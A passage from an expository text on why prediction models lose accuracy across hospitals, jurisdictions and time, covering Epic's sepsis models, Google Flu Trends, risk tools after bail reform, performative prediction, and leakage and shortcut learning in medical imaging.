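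Critics of the model tend to be too sure how much of version 1's weakness came from this input. Kamran and colleagues compared version 1 with a simple model they built from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. When they excluded predictions made after the first sign of treatment, version 1's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, but the simple model's also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Early predictions are harder for any model because the record contains less information. Version 1's additional fall of 0.06 is consistent with a reliance on clinicians' decisions, but it is less than half of the total fall of 0.15.

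Version 2 still uses medication records, but it seems to depend less on what clinicians have already noticed. At Mass General Brigham, its AUROC for the research definition did not fall when Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before an order for antibiotics or blood cultures, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test, which doctors often order at the first suspicion of sepsis.

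### How and when staff record events

Like antibiotic orders, the timing of blood tests reflects a hospital's routines as well as its patients. Without a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test, version 2's scores are unreliable in a patient's first hour, and Epic recommends ignoring them. How often this matters depends on how fast a hospital draws and processes blood. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 at four health systems and had to exclude sepsis patients who met the criteria within the first hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10 percent of sepsis cases at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and 30 percent at Michigan. The published accuracy figures therefore omit patients whom the hospitals still have to treat.

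Missing values cause similar problems. To run the model, staff at Mass General Brigham had to match each input to its equivalent in their own records, and they treated a blank entry for oxygen delivery as room air. A convention like this probably explains why recorded oxygen had opposite meanings in Boston and Dresden.

### Who the patients are

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of version 1, covering 11 sites and 922,754 patients. The pooled AUROC was 0.65 (95 percent confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70), and the whole interval lies below Epic's range. This average describes few hospitals well, because individual sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 and little of that variation was due to chance. Nine of the 11 sites came from a single study, so the pooled figure depends heavily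 on that group of hospitals.

Differences between the hospitals' patients may help explain the variation. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, version 1 did worse in that study where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. About 12 percent of stays involved sepsis at the two hospitals with the lowest AUROCs (0.54 and 0.56), compared with 4 to 8 percent at the other seven.

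A likely explanation for the lower AUROC is that the patients without sepsis were also very ill. Someone recovering from chemotherapy may have a fast heartbeat, a fever and an abnormal blood count without having sepsis. At a hospital with many such patients, it is harder for the model to tell who has sepsis. The frequency of sepsis cannot be the direct cause, because label shift alone leaves AUROC unchanged.

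A model's performance can also vary between the departments of one hospital. At Mass General Brigham, version 2's AUROC for sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026) reports that, at a single institution, 95 percent of the clinical variables used as inputs were significantly associated with sepsis in the emergency department, compared with 38 percent in intensive care. Only lactate had a consistent association in all nine services. The number of patients in each service also affects which associations reach significance, so these percentages probably exaggerate the contrast.

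An AUROC can therefore rise or fall just because the test includes different people. In more than two thirds of the visits that Dutta and colleagues analysed, the patient went home from the emergency department. Most of those patients were at little risk of sepsis and easy to rank below the sick ones. Under the research definition of sepsis, the AUROC was 0.89 over all visits but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. A hospital that wants alerts mainly for its wards should expect an AUROC closer to 0.75.

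### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. It replaces the logistic regression with a large set of decision trees, and Epic trains it to predict sepsis under a different definition. Each health system can also tune it on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four systems that had tuned it this way. To compare the sites, they found the cutoff score that would catch 60 percent of sepsis cases at each one.

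| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Positive predictive value at that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The scores in the fourth column show why a hospital should not copy another's threshold. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60 percent of its cases at Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would have had many more false alarms at Michigan's threshold of 14. Tuning probably contributes to the difference, since it turns one product into four somewhat different models whose scores may not be comparable. Dutta and colleagues also note that a score of 60 does not mean a 60 percent risk.

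A model's alerts can be less reliable at a hospital where its AUROC is higher. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a larger share of alerts were justified in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. Michigan did poorly on both measures. Its patients stayed longer than those at Emory or MetroHealth. The model scored a typical patient there 93 times, compared with 11 times at MetroHealth, and each score is another chance for a false alert.

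Wong and colleagues ran versions 1 and 2 on the same patients, and version 2 had the higher AUROC and positive predictive value at every site. Version 1's AUROCs in this comparison ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so comparing version 2 with the old figure of 0.63 would overstate the gain.

The study cannot show whether local tuning produced the improvement, because the type of model, the predictors and the target definition changed at the same time. Separating the effect of tuning from the other changes would require running an untuned copy of version 2 on the same patients. All four systems tuned the model before using it, so there is no untuned result from these sites.

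Epic has relied on this study to answer its critics. When TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* covered the meta-analysis, a company spokesperson replied that most of the included studies had tested first-generation models. The spokesperson said that the current sepsis model has built-in tools for adapting to each site, and that independent researchers had validated it at four health systems. The company added that it already advises customers to validate and customise its models locally.

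The old results are still relevant, although the point about versions is fair and Patel and colleagues acknowledge that several of the models now have successors. In August 2025, Epic counted 95 organisations using version 2 and more than 100 still using version 1. The four-site study that Epic cites also found large differences between sites after tuning.

### What staff do with the alerts

A correct alert is useful only if it changes the patient's treatment. In the 2021 Michigan study, version 1 flagged 843 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, but only 183 of those flagged (7 percent of all sepsis patients) had not received timely antibiotics. At a hospital where doctors were slower to give antibiotics, the same model with the same AUROC could have helped many more people.

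How disruptive false alarms are also depends on staffing. Wong and colleagues calculated that a hospital would have to deal with 21 to 35 of version 2's alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. A dedicated nurse who screens alerts might manage this, but busy ward doctors might start to ignore the alerts. Silencing repeat alerts for some hours after the first reduces interruptions but doesn't make any single alert more likely to be right.

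For these reasons the threshold is a local decision even when the model comes from elsewhere. Patel and colleagues compared two studies of Epic's index for predicting death within a year, both of which used a threshold of 45. Among patients with metastatic cancer, the index flagged 63 percent of those who died and 30 percent of those who survived. Among people aged 65 or older in the general population of another health system, it flagged 23 percent and 2 percent, respectively. A team that wants to offer end-of-life care conversations to most of the people who need them would find the threshold tolerable in the first group and far too high in the second.

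### A successful transfer: Sepsis Watch in Ohio

Models can also perform well at a new institution without local tuning. Sepsis Watch is a neural network built at Duke University in North Carolina and trained on patients from 2014 and 2015. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the model on 205,005 visits in 2020 and 2021 to four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The AUROCs ranged from 0.906 to 0.960, compared with 0.83 to 0.94 in tests at Duke. The model's performance therefore appears not to have declined, despite the change of location, a gap of more than four years and the pandemic.

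The preprint *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch* reports that, at a threshold of 0.9, the model caught between 52 and 58 percent of cases at all four departments. Sensitivity was thus nearly the same everywhere with a single threshold, whereas the tuned versions of Epic's model needed thresholds from 14 to 37. The positive predictive value still varied from 17 to 26 percent, a pattern close to pure label shift. It was lowest at the department with the highest AUROC, where only 1 percent of visits involved sepsis.

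Differences in a sepsis model's performance between departments can greatly affect their plans. If managers had required 20 percent of alerts to be correct, the model would have caught 76 percent of cases at the busiest department but only 27 percent at the one where sepsis was rarest.

Several features of the test made success more likely. Valan and colleagues used a definition of sepsis that a computer can apply to any hospital's records, so the outcome meant the same thing at each site. They tested the model only in emergency departments, where most patients are not very ill and ranking is easiest. The definition also relies on vital signs and laboratory results that the model receives as inputs. The four departments belong to one health system, so their record-keeping practices are likely to differ less than those of four unrelated hospitals. The predictions transferred, but because the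 test was retrospective, it does not show whether Ohio's nurses would have acted on them as Duke's do.

### A failure between similar trials

If a shared definition and similar patients were enough, models would transfer easily between clinical trials, which strictly control both. Adam Chekroud and colleagues tested this in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (2024), using data from five international trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia, with about 1,500 patients in all. They trained models to predict, from information collected at the start of treatment, whether a patient's symptoms would improve over four weeks.

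The models predicted well within the trial that supplied their training data, but did no better than chance on patients from the other trials. Predictions did not improve when Chekroud and colleagues trained models on four trials together and tested them on the fifth. Combining trials should have helped if the only problem was that each trial was too small or too unusual.

Sepsis Watch predicts a condition that usually has measurable signs before it develops, and those signs come from the same disease in Ohio and North Carolina. By contrast, no equally strong sign is known that predicts whether someone with schizophrenia will respond to a drug. A flexible model may therefore fit whatever distinguishes the responders in one trial, such as how the clinics recruited patients or how their staff rated symptoms, and those patterns may not hold in the next. The trials can't establish which of these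 explanations is right, but they do show that a good result within one trial is weak evidence that a model will work in another, even for patients with the same diagnosis who take similar drugs.

### The portability trap in public services

Courts, welfare offices and tax authorities often buy models that another agency has used, and the two agencies' settings may differ more than those of two hospitals. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Andrew Selbst and colleagues named the "portability trap", the common mistake of assuming that a system designed for one social setting will remain accurate and fair in another.

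They traced the mistake to the habit of writing reusable code. The habit serves programmers well, since the same routine can sort hospital records and tax returns. Machine learning encourages people to treat decisions the same way. Once a developer has described hiring, lending and bail as predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a table of inputs, one program can handle all three. But the description leaves out what makes each decision right or wrong, such as what the law allows, how much harm a mistake does and who suffers it. A court and an employer, or even two courts, can reasonably want different things from a "fair" prediction.

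Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, point out that "representative" has several meanings, from "typical" to "matching the population in its proportions" to "including everyone". Buyers who take comfort in a claim that the training data were representative may not know which meaning was intended. A dataset can closely match a country's population without resembling the population of any of its counties. A sample matched on age and sex may still differ from the population on other variables, and no sample can match a population on every variable.

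OxRec, a tool that estimates the risk of violent reoffending after release from prison, illustrates the practical effects of moving a model between jurisdictions. Seena Fazel and colleagues, who published it in 2016, built it from the records of some 37,000 people released from Swedish prisons and tested it on about 10,000 others. It uses 14 items, such as age, previous violent crime and drug use. Its c-index, a measure similar to AUROC but suited to time-to-event data, was 0.74. At the cut-off they chose for reoffending within two years, its sensitivity was 67 percent and its specificity 70 percent, and 37 percent of the people it flagged reoffended violently.

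In 2019 Fazel and colleagues tested OxRec on about 9,000 people released from prison in the Netherlands. The c-index for violent reoffending within two years was 0.68, so the tool ranked people less well than in Sweden but still clearly better than chance. But its probabilities were wrong, and the researchers had to recalibrate them to match the observed reoffending rates.

Part of this was predictable because violent reoffending was less common in the Dutch group. The Swedish accuracy figures imply that about 21 percent of that test group reoffended violently within two years, compared with 16 percent of the Dutch group. Even if the tool had kept its Swedish sensitivity and specificity, the share of flagged people who went on to reoffend would have fallen from 37 to 30 percent. Recalibrating the tool corrects its stated risks but does not restore its lost ability to rank people by risk.

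Recalibration also doesn't establish what the corrected number measures. Both countries count registered offences, and those counts depend on how victims report crimes and how police and prosecutors pursue them, as well as on how people behave. If police patrol one district more heavily, its residents will have more registered offences for the same conduct, and a tool recalibrated to local records will rate them as more dangerous. A tax authority that imports a model for selecting audits has a similar problem, because its records contain only the evasion that past auditors looked for and found.

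The right cut-off also depends on how the score is used. One prison service might offer addiction treatment to everyone with a high score, while another might delay those people's release. A false positive would waste a treatment place in the first service but keep someone in prison for extra months in the second.

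## Changes over time, including those the model causes

A model that stays at one site can also fail, because conditions there change. Outside events such as an epidemic change who appears in the data and how people behave. New rules or recording practices change what the data mean. People also act on the model's predictions, which can change the outcomes it was meant to predict. These changes can produce the same fall in accuracy, but they call for different responses. Retraining on recent data often helps after an outside event, but it can make matters worse if the model's own use caused the change.

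### Google Flu Trends

In November 2008 Google launched Flu Trends, which used web searches to estimate the share of American doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects the official figures from clinics, a process which takes a week or two. Google compared 50 million common searches with the official figures for 2003 to 2007, kept the 45 that matched best, and fitted a simple linear model to them.

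Google Flu Trends failed within a year. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, found that it detected only about 3 percent of the extra doctor visits for flu-like illness during the first wave of swine flu in spring 2009. Google rebuilt the model that September using data from the pandemic. In the winter of 2012–13, the new version estimated 2.7 times as many extra visits as the official figures showed. In the worst week, it estimated that flu-like illness accounted for 10.56 percent of doctor visits, while the official figure was 4.52 percent.

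The weekly estimates still correlated closely with the official figures during both failures, with an $R^2$ of about 0.9. Correlation measures whether two series rise and fall together, so, like AUROC, it doesn't change if every estimate is too high by the same factor.

One explanation is that some search terms had matched the flu figures by chance. *The Parable of Google Flu*, a 2014 article by David Lazer and colleagues, points out that Google was fitting 50 million candidate terms to only 1,152 data points. Its engineers had to remove searches about high school basketball, which is also popular in winter. A model that had partly learned to detect winter would miss an outbreak in spring, so this explanation fits the 2009 failure well. It is less able to explain why the model badly overestimated a winter epidemic.

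Copeland, Romano and colleagues at Google, in *Google Disease Trends*, blamed that error on heavy news coverage, which they said had led worried people to search for flu. Their software filtered out spikes lasting a few days but not a season-long surge. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, called the evidence for this explanation tenuous. Google's chart of news coverage appeared to start only in 2010, so it omitted the swine flu scare of 2009. The estimates were also about 65 percent too high in the first week of 2012, a year before the coverage that Google blamed. News probably contributed to the peak in January 2013, but it doesn't explain well why the estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks from August 2011.

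Changes to the search engine fit that long run of errors better. Google reported in June 2011 that it had begun suggesting additional searches, and in February 2012 that it was listing possible diagnoses when people typed symptoms such as "fever". Either change could produce more flu searches from the same number of ill people. The evidence is circumstantial, though, because Google never published the full list of search terms, so outsiders couldn't test the explanation directly.

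Google kept the model's search terms secret because publicity could change the data the model used. When the *New York Times* printed one of the terms in 2008, searches for it rose immediately.

Retraining on newer data alone would not have solved the problem. When Copeland and colleagues retrained the same model on data up to 2012, its estimate for the worst week was still 8.21 percent. Google introduced a revised model in 2013, but Lazer and colleagues found that its estimates were too high in 23 of the next 31 weeks. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

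The searches did contain useful information. In *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, Kandula and Shaman (2019) corrected each Flu Trends estimate using the previous three weeks of official figures and Google's estimates. This reduced the mean squared error by 89 percent in 2012–13 and by 44 percent over the other seasons. In those other seasons, the corrected estimates were more accurate on average than the CDC's early figures, which rely on incomplete reports. Flu Trends therefore failed largely because it kept using a fixed relation between searches and illness when recent data could have revealed the error.

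### Sepsis alerts during COVID-19

Researchers led by a team at the University of Michigan counted alerts from the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model at 24 American hospitals before and after the first COVID-19 patients arrived in 2020. Daily alerts rose by 43 percent even though the number of patients fell by 35 percent, so alerts per patient more than doubled. The Michigan hospital turned its alerts off that April.

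These figures measure the burden on staff, not how many of the extra alerts were wrong. Hospitals had postponed routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and severe COVID-19 can itself cause sepsis. The pandemic probably produced both covariate shift, because the patients changed, and concept shift, because a new disease caused the same fever and rapid breathing as the infections in the training data.

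### New records and old rules

A change in record-keeping can make a model's predictions worse even if the patients stay the same. In 2008 a Boston hospital changed its intensive care staff's record-keeping software. Bret Nestor and colleagues reported in 2019 that the AUROC of one model for predicting death fell by 0.29 when they trained it on older records and tested it on newer ones. The drop was only 0.06 when they grouped equivalent entries from the two systems under shared clinical concepts, so most of the loss came from the way staff recorded care.

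Changes in the law can have a similar effect. Many American courts use risk tools to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit a new crime if released before trial. In *Danger Ahead*, Koepke and Robinson call these tools' predictions "zombie predictions" when the tools were trained on cases from before a bail reform. If the reform introduces text reminders or help with transport, the same defendant becomes more likely to attend court, but the tool still gives the old risk estimate.

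In two field studies in New York City, Alissa Fishbane, Aurelie Ouss and Anuj Shah found that clearer summons forms and text reminders reduced missed court dates by 13 to 21 percent. These cases involved low-level offences, but suppose reminders cut another defendant's risk of missing court by 21 percent, from 30 percent to about 24 percent. A judge who relied on the old estimate and detained everyone above 25 percent would jail this person. The error would stay hidden, since someone in jail cannot show that they would have come to court.

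This problem is hard to avoid when a state adopts a tool as part of the reform, because all the training data then predate the change. But a reform doesn't always lower the observed risk. New Jersey almost eliminated money bail in 2017 and introduced a risk tool at the same time. Its judiciary reported that the court appearance rate fell slightly, from 92.7 percent for defendants in 2014 to 89.4 percent for those in 2017. The state was also releasing people whom judges would once have detained, so the two groups are not directly comparable. Liu, Raji and colleagues note that the effects of such tools are difficult to separate from those of wider reforms (*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, 2025). Koepke and Robinson give a good reason to measure risk again after a reform, but finding the size and even the direction of the error requires new data.

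### Predictions that change the outcome

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that an influential economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give modern examples. When a website predicts that someone will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes them more likely to watch it. A navigation app's prediction that a road will be empty attracts drivers to that road, which makes the prediction less accurate.

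In the 1950s Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can come true even if it affects the outcome. Suppose a pollster forecasts a candidate's share of the vote, and the actual share responds smoothly to the forecast. A forecast of 0 percent cannot be too high and a forecast of 100 percent cannot be too low, so some forecast in that range must equal the result it causes.

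Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, extended this idea to learned models. They write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from using a model with parameters $\theta$. The deployment distribution now depends on the model. If a developer repeatedly retrains on the data that the previous model produced, the next model is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\left[\ell(Z;\theta)\right],$$

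where $\ell$ is the loss. A model is performatively stable if this procedure returns the same model, so that it is the best fit to the data its own use creates.

One of their examples can be told as a story about a bank, with exaggerated numbers. Half the borrowers have missed a payment before. When the bank treats everyone as having a 50 percent risk and charges them all the same interest, 70 percent of those who have missed a payment default. The bank then starts setting interest rates by predicted risk. Each extra percentage point of predicted risk raises the interest enough to add a quarter of a point to the actual risk.

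| Model | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 75% |
| Second | 75% | 76.3% |
| Third | 76.3% | 76.6% |
| Stable | 76.7% | 76.7% |

The first prediction is 20 points above the old 50 percent, so it adds 5 points to the default rate. Each retraining then shrinks the gap between prediction and outcome to a quarter of its size. If each point of prediction instead added more than one point to the default rate, the gap would grow, and the predictions would climb towards 100 percent.

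### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the sensitivity of the data, the most that the distribution can move per unit change in the model's parameters. The curvature $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values. The smoothness constant $\beta$ limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change. Retraining moves the model less when curvature is high and more when sensitivity is high. After $k$ rounds, the distance from the stable model is at most $(\varepsilon\beta/\gamma)^k$ times the original distance. In the bank example, the ratio $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is 0.25.

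The theorem requires a loss with positive curvature everywhere, which neural networks generally lack, so it doesn't cover them. It also assumes that a model produces the same data however long it has been in use. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on real credit data but simulated how applicants would respond, so the test doesn't measure how strongly real borrowers respond.

A stable model can still be a bad one. The bank's stable predictions are correct, but its interest rates raised the default rate by almost 7 percentage points. The bank could reduce its average squared error from 0.179 to 0.170 by predicting 90 percent for the risky group and 10 percent for the other. The actual default rates would become 80 and 20 percent. The predictions would be less well calibrated, but defaults would be easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing error by changing outcomes "steering",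 as opposed to learning. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate prediction is possible however predictions affect the data, but shows that the resulting predictions are often undesirable.

### Patrols and recorded crime

Suppose two districts have equal amounts of crime, but 60 percent of past records come from district A because police used to patrol it more. A model trained on these records predicts that 60 percent of crime will occur there, and police divide their patrols accordingly. If they record only the offences that patrols see, district A again supplies 60 percent of the records, and retraining on them produces the same model. The model is performatively stable, but it overestimates district A's share of crime, and it will appear accurate for as long as police use it.

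The error grows if police concentrate on the district with the higher prediction. If A gets 80 percent of the patrols, it will supply 80 percent of the new records, and the next model will rate it as even more dangerous.

Retraining can also exaggerate a real difference. Suppose district A has 10 percent more crime than district B, patrols start out equal, and police reallocate them every month in proportion to the latest records. Each retraining multiplies the ratio of A's patrols to B's by 1.1. After ten rounds, A has 72 percent of the patrols but only 52 percent of the crime. Danielle Ensign and colleagues proved in 2018 that a simplified version of this process eventually sends every patrol to the district with more crime.

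Records that don't depend on patrols weaken the feedback loop. In the example with equal crime, suppose half of all records come from residents' calls, which are split evenly between the districts. A's share then falls from 60 to 55 percent after one retraining and to 52.5 percent after two. This correction requires residents of both districts to be equally willing to call. Patrols may also deter crime, as Perdomo and colleagues note. More patrols would then reduce the number of offences while better detection increased the share that police record. Researchers can't separate these effects using crime records alone.

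Evidence from actual policing is limited. In a 2016 simulation, Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran a published policing algorithm on drug crime records from Oakland, California. The algorithm would have sent police mainly to Black and low-income neighbourhoods, although survey data suggested that drug use was much more evenly spread. In 2018 Jeffrey Brantingham and colleagues reported a randomised trial in Los Angeles that found no significant difference in the racial mix of arrests between patrols guided by an algorithm and patrols guided by human analysts. The trial covered burglary and vehicle crime, which victims often report themselves, so the feedback loop should be weaker there than for drug offences. It also compared the algorithm with existing practice, which may itself have been biased.

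### Alerts that prevent the outcome

In medicine, acting on a correct prediction can make it look wrong. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 30 percent of a group of patients will deteriorate without extra care. The hospital issues an alert for any predicted risk above 20 percent, and the resulting treatment prevents two thirds of the cases. Only 10 percent of the group now deteriorate, so the model appears to overestimate their risk threefold. Its AUROC may also fall, because these patients now do better than patients with a predicted risk of 15 percent, who received no alert.

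If the hospital retrains on the new records, the model predicts a 10 percent risk for the group and stops issuing alerts. Without treatment, the deterioration rate returns to 30 percent. The next retraining restores the alerts, and the cycle repeats. Each period without alerts leads to 200 more cases of deterioration per 1,000 such patients. The convergence theorem does not apply because a small change in the prediction, from just below the threshold to just above it, causes a large jump in the outcome.

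Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, found a way to reach stability even with such jumps. The developer produces successive models with a learning algorithm whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight, then chooses among them at random. Farina and Perdomo proved that this mixture becomes stable however people respond to the predictions.

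But stability would not solve the hospital's problem. A stable mixture could consist of models that predict just above and just below 20 percent. Half the patients would then get alerts, and on average 20 percent would deteriorate, matching the predictions. If the hospital kept the original model, its predictions would look less accurate, but only 10 percent of patients would deteriorate.

Treatment can hide patients' risk in the data even before anyone uses a model. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that had learned to predict a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. Doctors had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that used the model to decide who could safely go home would have withdrawn the care that kept these patients alive.

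In a 2023 simulation based on intensive care records from New York and Boston, Akhil Vaid and colleagues estimated the harm from retraining a model. They assumed that doctors acted on the model's predictions of death and prevented some of the deaths. After one retraining on the altered records, the model lost 9 to 39 percent of its specificity at a sensitivity of 90 percent. The harm in a real hospital would depend on how often staff followed the predictions and how well the treatment worked.

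Some deployed systems change outcomes enough to matter for retraining. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which an advising programme that used student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. A model trained only on students who did not receive this advice would underestimate the graduation rate of those who did by about 7 points on average.

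The evidence from Wisconsin's public schools, which use a model to identify pupils at risk of dropping out, is less consistent. Farina and Perdomo report that pupils just below the cutoff for extra help were more likely to graduate than those just above it, but Liu and colleagues cite an observational study of the same system that suggested little or no effect. The graduation records are a fair basis for retraining if the help has little effect, but if it works well, a model retrained on them could wrongly predict that the pupils who most need help would graduate without it.

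## Finding out whether a good result is spurious

A high score on held-out data shows that a model predicts well for cases like its training cases, but not which features it uses. The easiest tests for this check whether something trivial could have produced the same score, and they don't require looking inside the model.

### Baselines that cannot see the disease

A developer can train a second model using only information that shouldn't be enough to make the prediction, such as the hospital, the date or the edge of the image. If the second model scores almost as well as the original, the original's score is weak evidence that it has learned anything more.

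Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 patients, and 40 percent are ill at the first but only 5 percent at the second. A baseline that uses only the hospital to predict illness has an AUROC of 0.75 on the pooled patients, though it gives all patients at the same hospital the same score. A network that scores 0.80 on the patients' scans may therefore have learned very little about the disease. In the pneumonia data described earlier, a baseline of this kind reached 0.861. A sensible next step is to calculate the full model's AUROC within each hospital, as the researchers did there.

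Images also contain clues that are not recorded in the metadata. In 2020 Gianluca Maguolo and Loris Nanni blacked out the centre of chest X-rays, which removed most of the lungs, and trained networks to detect COVID-19 from what was left. The results were similar to those of networks given the whole image.

A more targeted baseline is a network that responds only to differences in contrast or sharpness, which *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* calls a shortcut detective. The researchers first checked that each detective responded to nothing else. Five versions scored close to chance (0.49 to 0.56) on X-rays without an artificial difference between the classes, and perfectly on X-rays with one. If such a network can predict the labels in a real dataset, the images of ill and healthy patients must differ in a way that has nothing to do with disease.

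A strong baseline shows that a shortcut was available, but the model may not have used it. Some metadata are legitimate predictors. Age predicts many diseases, so a good result from age alone isn't necessarily a problem, but a more complex model has to beat that score.

### Leakage

Leakage occurs when training or testing uses information that would not be available when the model makes a real prediction. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected published reports of this error and counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. Their extended list, in Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, included 648 papers in 30 fields when last updated in May 2024.

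The true number is probably much higher, because the list covers only papers that someone has checked. AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* calls the total a vast underestimate. In one review of legal research, 156 of 171 papers had leakage or a related error, compared with 18 of 122 in a review of neuroimaging. Averaging these shares would not give an overall rate, because the list would leave out any review that found no errors.

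Leakage often happens when researchers prepare the data before splitting it. Among 1,000 irrelevant measurements on 50 patients, for example, the best will typically have a correlation of about 0.45 with the outcome. An ordinary held-out test exposes this coincidence only if the researchers choose the measurement after setting the test patients aside. If they choose it using all 50 patients, it will seem to work on the test patients too, because their data influenced the choice.

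A model can also use a proxy for the outcome as an input, such as a drug that doctors prescribe only after diagnosis. The antibiotic orders in the sepsis model are less clear-cut, because they are available at prediction time but already reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis. Kapoor and Narayanan's definition of leakage also includes testing on cases from outside the population that the researchers make claims about, which overlaps with distribution shift.

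Kapoor and Narayanan themselves investigated civil war prediction, where four papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex models did better than logistic regression, a much older method. One team had filled in missing values in the training and test data together. This can leak the answer, because a procedure that sees the outcomes may fill each gap with a value that reflects them. Two other papers incorrectly reused a dataset with filled-in values, and the fourth used proxies for the outcome. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected these errors, the complex models were not substantially better in any of the four cases.

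Reading the papers would not have revealed any of these errors. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore propose that researchers fill in an information sheet in which they explain why each kind of leakage is absent. The sheet makes errors easier to find, but it doesn't prevent false claims, because nobody can verify it without the data and code.

Leakage makes a model's score too high even for new cases from the same source. If the model relies on a shortcut instead, its score can be correct for that source but a poor guide to how it will perform on any other.

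### Splitting by patient, site and date

A random split often puts related cases in both the training and test sets. If a patient has five X-rays, some may end up in each set, and a network can score well by recognising the patient. Putting all of a patient's images in the same set prevents this. Splitting by date prevents a model from training on data from after the test cases, an error that one review found in 11 of 58 software engineering papers. Splitting by site tests whether the model relies on features peculiar to the training hospitals.

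The split between training and test data should match the claim being tested. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models*, Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024) trained ten published kinds of model on images from 25 hospitals in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). They held out all cases from the Leeds area as an independent test site and also tested the models on images from a hospital in Granada, Spain. The models did about as well as radiologists on NHS patients but generalised poorly to the Spanish hospital. Testing only at another British hospital would therefore have supported using the models in Britain but not in Spain.

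The reason for the failure in Granada is unclear. The Spanish researchers selected and cropped the images by hand, and all the images came from one type of scanner. They also counted an image as positive only if the patient had tested positive within 24 hours of the scan, while the British window ran from 14 days before the scan to 28 days after it. The models also routinely failed in mild cases and in patients with other lung diseases, and an average over all patients would partly hide these failures.

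### The COVID-19 radiograph audit

Early in the pandemic, many researchers reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays almost perfectly. They had often taken the COVID-19 images from one source and the other images from another, so a baseline that used only each image's source would also have scored almost perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) investigated what such networks learn. Researchers had mostly published instructions instead of trained models, so the team built and audited hundreds of similar networks, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

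They used two datasets. One combined the NIH images from the pneumonia study with 408 COVID-19 images from scientific publications and websites. The other seemed fairer. It combined 96,270 images from a hospital in Valencia with 1,596 COVID-19 images from several hospitals in the same region.

DeGrave and colleagues found that networks trained on either dataset had an AUROC above 0.99 on new images from that dataset, but AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.76 on the other dataset. Guessing would give 0.5, so the networks lost about half of their advantage over guessing at new hospitals.

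Something other than shortcuts might have caused the drop, so the team tested other explanations. Simpler models showed the same drop, which suggests that the networks' complexity was not the cause. The meaning of the label might also have changed, because images in publications usually show visible disease, while the Valencia patients counted as positive if they had a positive laboratory test. But the drop remained when the researchers counted a Valencia image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it.

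To find the shortcuts, they started with saliency maps, which give every pixel a score for its influence on the prediction. Their method, called Expected Gradients, compares the image $x$ with reference images $x'$, here COVID-negative images from the training data:

$$\phi_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x',\alpha}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

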